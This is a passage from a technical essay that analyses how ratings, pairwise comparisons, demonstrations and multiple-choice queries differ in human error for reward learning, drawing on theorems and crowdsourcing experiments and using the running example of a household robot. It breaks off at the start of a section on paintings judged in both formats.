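$$\text{ratings: } \frac{d\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

with $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,\big(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\big)$, where no item's quality is further than $B$ from the average. The factor $\kappa$ shrinks as the items spread out. If one item is far better than another, everybody picks it, and the answers no longer reveal how much better it is.

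Both errors are proportional to $d/n$, so collecting more answers or adding items does not change which format is better. The better format depends only on the two noise levels and the spread of the items. Shah and colleagues therefore advise collecting a few answers in each format to questions whose true answers are known, estimating the noise, and using those estimates to choose a format.

But the theorem doesn't give the exact noise level at which comparisons become better than ratings, because its constants are too far apart. The gap is narrowest when the items are almost equal and $\kappa$ is close to its maximum of 1/4. Even then, the bounds guarantee that comparisons are better only if ratings are about nine times as noisy, and that ratings are better only if their noise is below 1.4% of the noise in comparisons. If qualities range up to one $\sigma_o$ either side of the average, the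 factor of nine becomes about 100. Real noise levels will nearly always lie between these limits. In a later version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) say that an exact boundary would require tighter constants, and leave it to future work.

The later version also shows that the error depends on which pairs people compare. The total squared error over all items grows as $d^2/n$ if people compare every pair, or one item with each of the others. It grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$ if they compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, because the relative position of the two ends then depends on every link. Ratings on a shared scale don't have this dependence.

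We can calculate an exact crossover for two items of nearly equal quality. Let $\theta$ be the true difference between them. If a person rates both, the difference between her ratings has mean $\theta$ and variance $2\sigma_c^2$. If she compares them, she picks the first with probability $\Phi(\theta/\sigma_o)$. Fisher information measures how precisely such answers determine $\theta$: with $N$ independent observations, the best estimate has a variance of about 1 divided by $N$ times the information in each. Near $\theta = 0$ the two values are

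$$I_{\text{two ratings}} = \frac{1}{2\sigma_c^2}, \qquad I_{\text{comparison}} = \frac{\phi(0)^2}{\Phi(0)\,(1-\Phi(0))\,\sigma_o^2} = \frac{2}{\pi\sigma_o^2}$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. The comparison carries more information when

$$\sigma_o < \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\sigma_c \approx 1.13\,\sigma_c$$

If people compare two items by silently rating each and subtracting, the noise in the comparison would be $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, or 1.41 times the noise of one rating. This is above the break-even threshold of 1.13, so the comparison would carry only 64% as much information as the two ratings. The comparison format would have to reduce this noise by about 20%, for whatever psychological reason, before one comparison became more informative than two ratings.

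The 20% penalty comes from discarding the size of the difference, and it applies only when someone pools many answers. With a hundred answers, the experimenter can average the differences between ratings but can only count how many comparisons favored each item. A single decision about which item is better depends only on their order, so a comparison is more accurate than two ratings if its noise is below 1.41.

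The calculation also sets one comparison against two ratings, which is fair if looking at the items takes most of the effort. If we count answers instead, two comparisons compete with two ratings, and the threshold rises from 1.13 to 1.60. Comparisons then win without any format advantage. This is a peculiarity of having only two items. For $d$ nearly equal items, an equal number of answers in each format, and comparisons spread over all pairs, the threshold is

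$$\frac{\sigma_o}{\sigma_c} < \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{d}{d-1}}$$

This is 1.38 for three items, 1.19 for ten, and close to 1.13 for long lists. A rating becomes more valuable as the list grows because it helps rank the item against all the others.

Comparisons need a larger advantage when items differ more. The table again shows one comparison against two ratings, and the true difference is in units of the comparison noise.

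| True difference | Error rate in comparisons | Comparison noise must be below | Advantage needed over subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 50% | 1.13 × rating noise | 20% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.94 × rating noise | 34% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.51 × rating noise | 64% |

In these figures, a comparison is most informative when the person is almost guessing, but the advice to ask easy questions can still hold when the robot knows less. Early on, it may be unsure whether the resident prefers fast or slow passes, and an easy question will settle that. Once it knows roughly how large a difference is, an answer it could have predicted adds little, and only close calls refine the estimate. Bıyık and colleagues likewise found that information gain selects particularly easy questions at the start of learning.

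All of this assumes independent Gaussian noise. If different people rate different items, differences in their leniency add to $\sigma_c$ and comparisons gain ground.

### What badly calibrated ratings still contain

When raters use a scale in different and unknown ways, each person's scores can still hold useful information beyond their order, contrary to what many researchers conclude. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. In their model, each reviewer has a private scale that converts true quality into a score. The scale can be any function, even one chosen by an adversary, as long as the reviewer gives better items higher scores.

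Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule for picking the better item is guaranteed to beat guessing when two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has compared the items, so a method that uses only each reviewer's ordering has to guess and is right half the time. Picking the item with the higher score may do no better. If one reviewer is so lenient that all her scores exceed all of the other's, the higher score only shows which item she received, so this rule is also right half the time.

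A randomised rule is. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + h(g)}{2}, \qquad \text{for example with } h(g) = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

where $g$ is the size of the gap between the scores. To see why this works, suppose that A is better and call the reviewers' scales $f_1$ and $f_2$. A's lead is $f_1(A) - f_2(B)$ under one assignment and $f_2(A) - f_1(B)$ under the other. The two leads add up to

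$$\big[f_1(A) - f_1(B)\big] + \big[f_2(A) - f_2(B)\big] > 0$$

because each reviewer would have scored A above B. So if one assignment makes B look better, the other makes A look better by a larger margin. A rule that follows large gaps more often than small ones will be right more than half the time.

For example, suppose A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.3. One reviewer reports true values, and the other adds 1 to every score. If the lenient reviewer scores B, A gets 0.8 and B gets 1.3, and the rule picks A with probability 1/3. If the lenient reviewer scores A, A gets 1.8 and B gets 0.3, and the rule picks A with probability 0.8. On average, it picks the better item 57% of the time. Wang and Shah extend the result to longer lists in which each reviewer scores two items. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, their method beats every method that uses only the orderings.

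The rule's gain over guessing is small, and its protection against bad scales makes it less accurate when the scores are true. In simulations with two reviewers, it made about 9% fewer errors than guessing when one reviewer was biased, and about 25% fewer when both reported true values. Trusting the higher score would have made no errors in the second case.

The result doesn't undermine the argument that comparisons are more accurate, because Wang and Shah assume that a person's scores always agree with the order she would have given. They exclude quick crowdsourcing tasks, where this may not hold. Shah and colleagues studied crowdsourcing and found that most direct comparisons contained fewer errors than orderings computed from scores. (Nihar Shah is an author of both papers.) Wang and Shah's theorem is therefore a reason to keep the scores that careful people have already given, as in peer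 review. The theorem is much less useful for a household robot with one resident, who can order all the passes herself.

### A separate error level for each format

Jeon and colleagues apply the choice model to many more formats by specifying the set of options behind each answer. If the resident presses the off switch, she has chosen to have the robot stop where it is rather than complete its trajectory. If she punishes the robot for a pass, they interpret this as a choice of the pass she expected over the pass she saw, because experiments have shown that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. A thumbs-down is then a comparison with an expectation that the robot can't observe. A resident who expected a terrible pass may approve of a mediocre one, and the robot will overrate that pass unless it knows what she expected.

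The model gives every format its own rationality coefficient. For answers $c_1, \dots, c_n$, each from its own option set $C_i$, the probability of the whole collection is

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(\beta_i\, r(c_i))}{\sum_{c \in C_i} \exp(\beta_i\, r(c))}$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward of the trajectory that answer $c$ stands for. The robot can use this formula to combine a demonstration with ten comparisons and a correction. It can also calculate the expected information gain of each format and ask for the best one. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were best when the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later for fine adjustments.

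The formula makes two assumptions about human error. The first is that people make mistakes that lose a lot of reward much less often than mistakes that lose a little. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming only that a person settles, on average, for an option within some distance of the best. This gives a reason for the form but doesn't determine the value of $\beta$ for any format. The second assumption is that errors are independent given the reward function, since otherwise the robot couldn't multiply the probabilities.

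Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong $\beta$ by simulating people in small grid worlds where the colour of each square determined its reward. They compared a robot that assumed $\beta = 1$ with one that fitted $\beta$ to 20 practice answers, and measured each robot's regret, the reward it lost by acting on the reward function it had learned instead of the true one. The robot with the fitted value did almost as well as one given the true value. The robot that assumed $\beta = 1$ did much worse when the simulated people were noisy, because it gave their mistaken answers too much weight.

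Overestimating $\beta$ makes a robot overconfident. Suppose the resident prefers slow passes by one point and has a true $\beta$ of 1, so she errs in 27% of comparisons. At least three of her first five answers will be wrong about 12% of the time. If exactly three are wrong, a robot that started undecided and assumes $\beta = 1$ becomes 73% sure that she prefers fast passes. A robot that assumes $\beta = 5$ becomes more than 99% sure and may then stop asking.

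Ghosal and colleagues prove a related result for any option set. If a person picks an option worth $\Delta$ less than the best, the probability of that answer under her true reward function is at most $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. For $\Delta = 2$, this bound is 0.14 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.00005 at $\beta = 5$, so a single mistake can nearly rule out her true reward function.

They recommend choosing a low estimate of $\beta$ when its value is uncertain. They support this partly with a proposition that if the person never errs, her true reward function fits her choices at least as well as any other, whatever $\beta$ the robot assumes. The proof leaves out the denominator of the choice model, and the proposition fails in general. Suppose her true reward for 0.6 is one point higher than for 0.9, and the robot is also considering a reward function in which it is three points higher. With $\beta = 1$, her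 choice of 0.6 has a probability of 73% under the true function and 95% under the other, so the other fits better. The case for a low estimate therefore depends on the simulations and the danger of overconfidence, which are still fairly good reasons.

Underestimating people's reliability can also cause problems when the robot chooses between formats. In one simulation, people were very reliable in comparisons ($\beta = 10$) and very unreliable in demonstrations ($\beta = 0.1$). A robot that assumed $\beta = 1$ for every format undervalued comparisons and overvalued demonstrations, and using the correct values to choose queries made a large difference. In another simulation, the default was too high for every format, and the correct values mattered mainly for interpreting the answers.

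The best format can change with $\beta$ even if people are equally rational in every format. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative at high values of $\beta$, while comparisons were more informative at low values. In an example with ten possible passes, only two would reveal whether the resident likes speed. The one she likes is worth 1 point, and the other nine are worth 0. At $\beta = 1$, her demonstration is one of the two revealing passes only 32% of the time, and it carries 0.05 bits on average. A comparison between those two passes carries 0.16 bits, because the robot has already removed the uninformative options. At high $\beta$, removing them matters less, and a demonstration can single out one of many possible reward functions, while a comparison can only divide them in two. This weakens the case for the common practice of always starting with demonstrations.

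Fitting $\beta$ also helps with some kinds of systematic error. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who neglected the future, people who attended only to the most intense moments, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. A fitted $\beta$ reduced regret from demonstrations in the first two groups but didn't help with optimism. Even where it helped, regret often stayed higher than for a robot that knew the exact bias.

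They also tested seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned reward functions. Fitting $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study confirms that a robot benefits from knowing which format is unreliable. However, the researchers had deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery, so the study isn't evidence that people are generally worse at demonstrating than at comparing.

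### Equal noise and no noise

Two later analyses rank formats without measuring human error. Metz and colleagues simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which score a whole cluster of similar situations) and comparisons between two such clusters. They generated 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type, added noise at several levels, and trained reward functions on it.

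Other formats often matched or beat comparisons. As noise increased, the reward functions learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true rewards than those learned from descriptions. Metz and colleagues take these results as a challenge to the assumption that comparisons are the better format.

These results show how well a learning algorithm tolerates the amount of noise the researchers chose for each format. At a noise level of 0.1, a ten-point rating has noise with a standard deviation of about one point, and the positions and movements in a demonstration shift by a tenth of their usual variation. There is no evidence that an equally careless person would produce these amounts of noise in the two formats. For comparisons, the simulation adds noise to the underlying rewards and flips the answer if their order changes. If the noise for each item is independent,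 this is equivalent to subtracting one noisy internal rating from another, so the simulation rules out in advance any advantage from comparing items directly. But it also favours comparisons in one respect, because it leaves out pairs with very similar rewards, which people would get wrong most often. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fit the noise to human responses and call for experiments that would.

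*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* instead assumes an expert who never errs, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$ in every format. Each answer then rules out every reward function that contradicts it, and the best format is the one that leaves the fewest. With five queries, demonstrations left the fewest, because each implies that one trajectory is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited queries, comparisons did best, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

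Comparisons teach the robot more in the long run because they can cover any two trajectories, including two bad ones. If the resident demonstrates a pass at 0.6, the robot learns that 0.6 is her favourite, but a comparison can also reveal whether she prefers 0.3 or 0.9, which no number of perfect demonstrations will. This advantage depends on asking about the right pairs. In a grid world with lava, the robot learned more from emergency stops than from comparisons when it chose queries at random. People stopped it just before it reached the lava, while random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched the lava.

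Human error could change the five-query ranking, because demonstrations, which tell the robot the most per answer, can also mislead it the most. Suppose again that the resident's rewards are 2 for a pass at 0.3, 3 for 0.6, 1 for 0.9 and 0 for 1.2. If she overshoots and demonstrates 0.9, the robot correctly concludes that 0.9 is better than 1.2, but wrongly concludes that it is also better than 0.3 and 0.6. A mistaken comparison produces only one false conclusion. In either format, a robot that treats answers as certain will permanently rule out her true reward function after a single mistake.

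## Experiments with known correct answers

Most of these models assume people's error rates. Experimenters can measure these rates by asking about facts, such as which of two people is older, and checking the answers.

### Scoring and comparing the same items

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, who were randomly given either a scoring or a comparing version of the same questions. Scorers gave each item a number, such as a person's age. Comparers saw the items two at a time and picked the one with the larger number. Shah and colleagues turned the scores into orderings by comparing each scorer's answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error.

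Five of the experiments had correct answers. Participants judged how much of a box a circle filled, how old people in photographs were, how far apart two cities were, how high a piano note was, and how many spelling mistakes a paragraph contained. *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, the 2016 journal version, revised some of the figures, so the table gives both sets.

| Task | Items | Error, comparing | Error, scoring (2014) | Error, scoring (2016) | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
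|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 25 | 6% | 18% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 10 | 13% | 17% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 16 | 17% | 46% | 20% | 84 s | 305 s, revised to 144 s |
| Piano notes | 10 | 20% | 31% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling | 8 | 40% | 46% | 42% | 144 s, revised to 316 s | 525 s |

Comparers made fewer errors in every task, but the revision cuts the gap for city distances from 29 percentage points to 3. The revised figure is more believable. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the data and detected no difference between the formats on distances. With about 400 answers in each format, the reanalysis should have detected a 29-point gap. In the revised figures, the advantage of comparing ranges from 2 points for spelling to 11 for circles.

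These results don't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the comparers judged each pair directly, not from scores. But they don't show how different comparing and scoring are as mental processes. A comparer might form a private impression of each circle's size and pick the larger, while a scorer might form the same impressions but lose detail by writing down a round number. Two circles that fill 24% and 27% of their boxes could both get a score of 25. If this happens often, the scorers' extra errors should be largely ties.

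### Ties, pairing and effort

We can estimate the number of ties from the journal version, which gives a standard deviation for each error rate. Each ordering counts as 0 if it is right, ½ if it is a tie and 1 if it is wrong. If $m$ is the average and $s$ the standard deviation, the share of ties is

$$t = 4\,(m - m^2 - s^2)$$

and the share of wrong orderings is $m - t/2$. Rounding in the published figures makes each estimate uncertain by up to about three points.

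| Task | Comparers: wrong | Scorers: wrong | Scorers: tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 6% | 8% | 18% |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | about 0% |
| City distances | 17% | 17% | 6% |
| Piano notes | 20% | 25% | 8% |
| Spelling | 40% | 36% | 13% |

In the circle task, scorers put the items in the wrong order only slightly more often than comparers did. Ties account for most of the accuracy gap between the two groups, and for nearly all of it in the distance task. In the spelling task, scorers got the order wrong less often than comparers, because comparers had to pick a paragraph even when they couldn't tell which was worse.

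Counting a tie as half an error is equivalent to breaking it with a coin toss, which a robot learning a reward function doesn't have to do. It can treat a tie as a sign that the items are close, or ignore it. A comparison of two circles carries 0.67 bits, by the formula for the capacity of a noisy answer. The ordering from two scores carries 0.34 bits if the robot breaks ties at random, and 0.44 bits if it ignores them. Comparisons still give more information, but the difference is smaller than one would expect from the error rates of 6% and 17%.

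Comparing scores from consecutive questions probably helped the scorers. If people judge each item partly against the one before, as Stewart and colleagues argue, consecutive items should be the easiest to score in the right order. Scores given ten questions apart would also reflect any drift in how the person used the scale. By pairing only consecutive questions, Shah and colleagues also used only five of the 45 pairwise comparisons implied by each person's ten scores.

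That number follows from the counts in Rastogi and colleagues. They list 225 comparisons of the ten photographs and 275 orderings derived from scores, which fits 45 comparers and 55 scorers contributing five each. So comparers answered five questions about ages while scorers answered ten. Dividing the completion times by these counts gives about 6 seconds per answer for comparers and about 7 for scorers. For piano notes, both groups spent about 13 seconds per answer, and on the revised times a single comparison of distances or paragraphs took longer than a single score. Comparing is faster per pair of items mainly because it requires half as many answers.

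Everyone earned 20 cents, regardless of how long they took. At the median times for spelling, this comes to $2.28 an hour for comparers and $1.37 for scorers. Scorers therefore had more reason to rush, and some of their errors may be due to the pay rather than the format. Both groups also seem to have failed at the spelling task. An error rate of 40% is close to guessing, and many people probably skimmed the paragraphs without counting.

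### Whether the advantage is large enough

By the earlier crossover calculation, one comparison is more informative than two ratings only if it has at least 20% less noise than subtracting one rating from the other, and the required reduction grows as the items differ more. The revised error rates can be used to estimate the reduction in each task, assuming Gaussian noise and equally hard pairs within a task. Comparing would then have 34% less noise than subtraction for piano notes, which exceeds the required 30%. Spelling would fall just short, at 20% against a required 21%. The other three tasks would fall well short: 39% against 50% for circles, 15% against 37% for ages, and 12% against 33% for distances. The pairs were certainly not equally hard, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that people can be more accurate when comparing and still convey less about how much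 the items differ than they would by rating.

Shah and colleagues tested this on three tasks. They repeatedly drew five scorers and five comparers at random, pooled each group's answers to estimate the value of every item, put all values on a scale from −1 to 1, and measured the average squared error. The two formats had almost the same error for spelling (0.358 for comparing and 0.350 for scoring), and comparing had a slightly lower error for piano notes (0.444, against 0.508 for scoring). Both results fit the rough calculation. Comparers also recovered the order of the items more accurately in all three tasks, with half as many answers per person.

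For distances, comparing had about half the squared error of scoring (0.168 against 0.330), but this result is hard to trust. The order computed from the scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.085, so about 46% of pairs were the wrong way round. It's odd for five people's pooled estimates to do so badly when individuals get only 20% of their orderings wrong. A few careless people may have entered huge distances that dominated the averages, or the pooled estimates may have been affected by whatever problem produced the original error rate of 46%.

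### Taglines and search results

In the remaining two experiments, people judged advertising taglines for a product and the relevance of image-search results for the word "internet". These questions had no correct answers, so Shah and colleagues reported how often participants disagreed. The rates they reported in 2014 were 29% for comparing taglines and 31% for scoring them, and 22% and 27% for search results. The revised figures are 44% and 42% for taglines, and 31% and 35% for search results.

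These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, so they don't belong in an average with the error rates. The revised tagline figures no longer show an advantage for comparing, and they show very little agreement in either format, since people answering at random would disagree half the time.

The groups in these two experiments were also uneven. Judging from the response counts, 63 people compared search results and 37 scored them, while 61 compared taglines and 39 scored them. Assigning people by fair coin toss would produce splits at least this uneven about 1% and 4% of the time, respectively. The imbalance may be due to chance, but some people may have opened the longer scoring version and given up, which would leave a more patient group of scorers.

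### Testing for any difference at all

Rastogi and colleagues asked more broadly whether the two formats produce different answers in six of the experiments, leaving out circles. Their test checks whether, for every pair of items, a comparer is as likely to pick the first as a scorer is to give it the higher number. It measures how far apart the two groups' answers are, then shuffles the answers between the groups thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data look at least as different. The test ignores the correct answers, so it can detect a difference but can't show which format is more accurate.

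The test on all six tasks combined gave a p-value of 0.003, which is strong evidence that the formats differ somewhere. The evidence from the individual tasks is weaker.

| Task | p-value |
|---|---|
| Ages | 0.001 |
| Taglines | 0.083 |
| Search results | 0.187 |
| Piano notes | 0.514 |
| Spelling | 0.657 |
| City distances | 0.75 |

Only the age task shows a clear difference by itself. Combining the other five p-values by Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent tests, gives about 0.35, so the overall result seems to depend heavily on ten photographs. The test also treats answers as independent, although each person gave several. If careless people made errors on all their questions, the p-values would be somewhat too small.

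Rastogi and colleagues observe that the three lowest p-values belong to the more subjective tasks, and suggest that format matters more for subjective judgements. But a person's age is a fact, even if guessing it from a photograph feels subjective. The number of answers per pair could also explain the low p-value for the age task. Shah and colleagues mention that the pairs in that task didn't link all the photographs together, as would happen if everyone judged the same five pairs. Each pair would then have about 100 answers. In the distance task, 800 answers could be spread over as many as 120 pairs, leaving fewer than seven for each. An effect of format would then be much easier to detect in the age task, even if format mattered equally in both.

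For the same reason, the high p-values don't show that scoring and comparing are equivalent. The piano task has a p-value of 0.514, yet its revised error rates are 20% and 29%, a gap of 2.3 standard errors if answers are again treated as independent. The broad test loses power because it covers every possible difference between the formats, while a comparison of error rates covers only the one that matters here.

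### Probabilities and natural frequencies

Research on how to present statistics has found much larger effects. In 1995, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported that people solve certain probability problems more often when the numbers are given as counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) give an example adapted from that work in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*.

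In the probability version, a randomly chosen person has a 0.01% chance of being addicted to heroin. Everyone who is addicted has fresh needle pricks, and so does 0.19% of everyone else. How likely is it that a person with fresh needle pricks is addicted? The answer comes from Bayes' theorem:

$$\frac{100\% \times 0.01\%}{100\% \times 0.01\% + 0.19\% \times 99.99\%} \approx 5\%$$

In the other version, 10 out of 100,000 people are addicted. All 10 of them have fresh needle pricks, and so do 190 of the 99,990 people who are not addicted. How many of the people with needle pricks are addicted? The answer is 10 out of 200 (10 + 190), which is again 5%. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies, because they are what someone would get by observing a population and keeping a tally.

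McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined 90 effects from 30 papers and confirmed that natural frequencies help. Weber and colleagues cite average solution rates of 4% for probabilities and 24% for natural frequencies from the full meta-analysis, published in 2017. Even with natural frequencies, about three quarters of people got the answer wrong.

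Researchers disagree about why natural frequencies help. One explanation, which Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer call ecological rationality in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, is that evolution shaped the mind to process counts easily, since people met events one at a time long before anyone invented percentages. On the nested-sets account, natural frequencies help because they show clearly which groups are contained in others, so people can reason about them deliberately.

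The comparison of formats depends on whether the two versions present the same problem. Weber and colleagues argue that they are mathematically equivalent, because natural frequencies can follow rules with the same structure as those of probability. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the versions are informationally equivalent, since a reader can derive each from the other for any chosen population size, but they are not computationally equivalent. The probability version requires two multiplications before the addition and division. In the frequency version, the problem's writer has already done those multiplications to get the 10 and the 190.

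Counts make the problem easy only if they come from a single population. Suppose that 10 out of 100,000 people are addicted, that 1,000 out of 1,000 addicted people have needle pricks, and that 19 out of 10,000 other people do. These counts imply the same correct answer, but someone who adds and divides as before gets 1,000 out of 1,019, or 98%, because the counts being added no longer reflect how rare addiction is.

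McDowell and Jacobs found that the advantage of natural frequencies was smaller in "short menu" problems, which give people the combined figures directly (here, the share of people who are addicted and have needle pricks, and the share who have needle pricks at all). The probability and natural frequency versions then both need only a division. The advantage was also smaller when both versions came with a picture. These results are also what we would expect if natural frequencies help largely because part of the calculation is already done and the groups are easier to see, though neither result rules out an evolved talent for counts.

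Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave such problems to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers. Weber and colleagues found that many participants didn't use the easier method that the counts allowed. Instead, they translated the counts back into probabilities and then struggled with the harder formula. The researchers suggest that years of school lessons on probability had made this conversion a habit.

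This research has limited bearing on reward learning because it mostly changes how the question presents its information. The answer format often changes too, from a percentage to a count, but the evidence on that change is confusing. McDowell and Jacobs list a match between problem and answer format among the conditions that reduced the effect, while Weber and colleagues cite several studies in which a mismatch reduced it. The research does show that two questions with the same correct answer can differ sixfold in how often people find it.

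### Multiple-choice questions about programs

A recent experiment comes closer to reward learning, because the software has to infer what a person wants. In program synthesis, software writes a program from a few examples, and many programs may fit them. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Alice, who wants to blur every face except her own in a photo collection. If Alice is the only person smiling in her example, it fits both a program that blurs everyone except Alice and one that blurs everyone who isn't smiling.

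Earlier systems settle this with an input-output query, in which the user gets a new photo and must produce the correct result. Socrates, by Barnaby and colleagues, instead describes a hypothetical photo in words and asks which people should stay unblurred, offering up to four answers. It picks a description for which the remaining programs give different results, and groups the programs so that any answer eliminates a good share of them. It also favours questions that are simple to state.

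Barnaby and colleagues tested both kinds of query on 18 computer science students. Participants read a description of what the program should do, so each answer could be right or wrong, much as in experiments that assign people a reward function. Each student worked in three of four domains: reorganising tables, restructuring nested JSON files, editing images and searching for images. In each domain, they did one task with Socrates and one with an older system.

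Students answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice queries correctly and 64.1% of the input-output queries, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.00004). Barnaby and colleagues describe multiple choice as 38% more accurate, which is a relative figure (88.5 is 1.38 times 64.1). The absolute difference is 24.4 percentage points. The error rate was about two thirds lower with multiple choice, at 11.5% compared with 35.9%. Average times were similar, at 48 seconds for multiple choice and 56 for input-output, and the difference in speed was significant only for the table tasks.

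A choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, and a guess will be right a quarter of the time. An input-output answer can carry more information because it has far more possibilities, and a guess will almost never be right. But guessing can't explain the whole gap. If those who didn't know the answer had guessed at random among four options, students would still have known 84.7% of the answers. With only two options, the figure would be 77%, still well above 64.1%.

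A harder problem is that an input-output answer counts as wrong if any part of it is wrong. Suppose a photo contains five people and the user must decide whether to blur each one. There are 32 possible answers, so each answer can convey up to five bits. A user with an independent 8.5% chance of error on each face will get the whole photo right only 64% of the time. Students could therefore have been more accurate per decision with input-output queries than with multiple choice, and still have answered more of the input-output queries incorrectly.

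It is fairer to compare how likely a person is to finish the whole job without a mistake, since one wrong answer in these systems can eliminate the intended program. Barnaby and colleagues report the average number of queries each system needed with a simulated user who never erred. Assuming that students' errors were independent, we can combine these averages with the students' accuracy to estimate that likelihood.

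| Domain | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, input-output | Queries needed (multiple choice / input-output) | Chance of no mistakes (multiple choice / input-output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 4.4 / 5.1 | 75% / 48% |
| JSON files | 77.8% | 54.1% | 5.6 / 2.6 | 25% / 20% |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 4.1 / 3.7 | 60% / 13% |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 4.0 / 4.5 | 73% / 8% |

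For JSON files, multiple choice has a large advantage per query but needs more than twice as many queries, so most of the advantage disappears. In the other domains, the advantage remains. The calculation slightly favors the older systems, because they stop once the remaining programs agree on a fixed set of test inputs and so sometimes chose the wrong program even when every answer was correct. Given correct answers, Socrates found the right program in all 157 tasks, but with people who answer like these students, it would fail fairly often unless it allowed for mistakes.

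The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of response format. Students answering input-output queries had to find the relevant people and objects in real images, and Barnaby and colleagues report that they often misidentified or missed some. The multiple-choice queries described the scene in words, so students didn't have to find anything in an image. As with natural frequencies, part of the task was already done for people in the more successful format. An experiment on format alone would show both groups the same photo and ask one group to mark the faces and the other to choose among four marked copies.

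### From facts to preferences

Judging which circle is larger and judging which robot pass is better both require people to perceive the items, hold them in memory and turn an impression into an answer. If a format adds errors at these steps in the circle task, it should also add them when people report preferences. For example, people who create ties by rounding their estimates of area to the nearest five will probably also give many robot passes a 7.

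Factual experiments may even understate the advantage of comparing. Some errors come from false beliefs, which affect both formats and make the difference between them look smaller. For example, someone who thinks Austin is close to San Francisco will underestimate the distance and will also tend to choose wrongly in a comparison. Ages and distances are also measured in units everyone knows, whereas a score of 7 for a robot's behaviour has no agreed meaning, which gives raters more room to be inconsistent.

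Preferences can also be harder to judge in ways that these tasks don't capture. A circle has one area, but a resident judging a fast pass has to weigh the time it saves against the fright it gives her, and she may not have decided how much each matters. If she weighs them differently when comparing than when scoring, there is no known correct answer to show which format got her preference right. The tagline experiment, the closest of the seven to a question of taste, gives no sign that comparing helps more with such questions.

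A designer could ask residents which of two passes was faster, in both formats, and use the error rates to estimate how much noise comes from the video and the rating scale. This would take little effort and be worth doing before collecting preferences. But a lower error rate in one format would show only that it records people's perceptions more accurately. The test would not measure a resident's uncertainty about how fast she wants the robot to go.

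## Consistency of ratings and comparisons when no answer is known to be correct

No answer is known to be correct when people judge which of two paintings is better or which chatbot reply is more helpful, so researchers who compare response formats on such questions measure consistency instead of accuracy. Comparisons are usually more consistent than ratings, but whether they are also more accurate depends on why people agree.

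### How a shared bias raises agreement

Kendall's W measures how similarly several people rank the same items. If $m$ people rank $n$ items, and $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks they give item $i$, then without ties

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums. W is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking. If five people rank at random it averages 0.2, not 0, so it helps to convert it into the average correlation between two people's rankings, which is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$.

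To get a split-half correlation, researchers divide the group in half, combine each half's answers into one ranking, and correlate the two rankings. Repeat agreement is how often a person gives the same answer when a question comes up again.

A bias that everyone shares raises all three. Suppose a reader's judgement of a chatbot reply is the sum of the reply's true quality, a bonus for length that every reader gives, and an error private to that reader. If these vary independently across replies with variances $q$, $b$ and $e$, then

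$$\text{correlation between two readers} = \frac{q+b}{q+b+e}, \qquad \text{correlation with true quality} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{q+b+e}}$$

Suppose true quality and each reader's independent error both have a variance of 1 ($q = e = 1$). With no length bonus, two readers' ratings correlate at 0.50 with each other, and each reader's ratings correlate at 0.71 with true quality. If the length bonus also has a variance of 1, the correlation between readers rises to 0.67, while the correlation with quality falls to 0.58. The readers agree more because they make the same mistake of favoring longer replies. Each reader also agrees more with their own earlier ratings, since a reply's length doesn't change between readings.

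A response format could have this effect if it makes a shortcut easier to take. For example, showing two replies side by side makes it easy to judge them by length.

### Paintings judged in both formats

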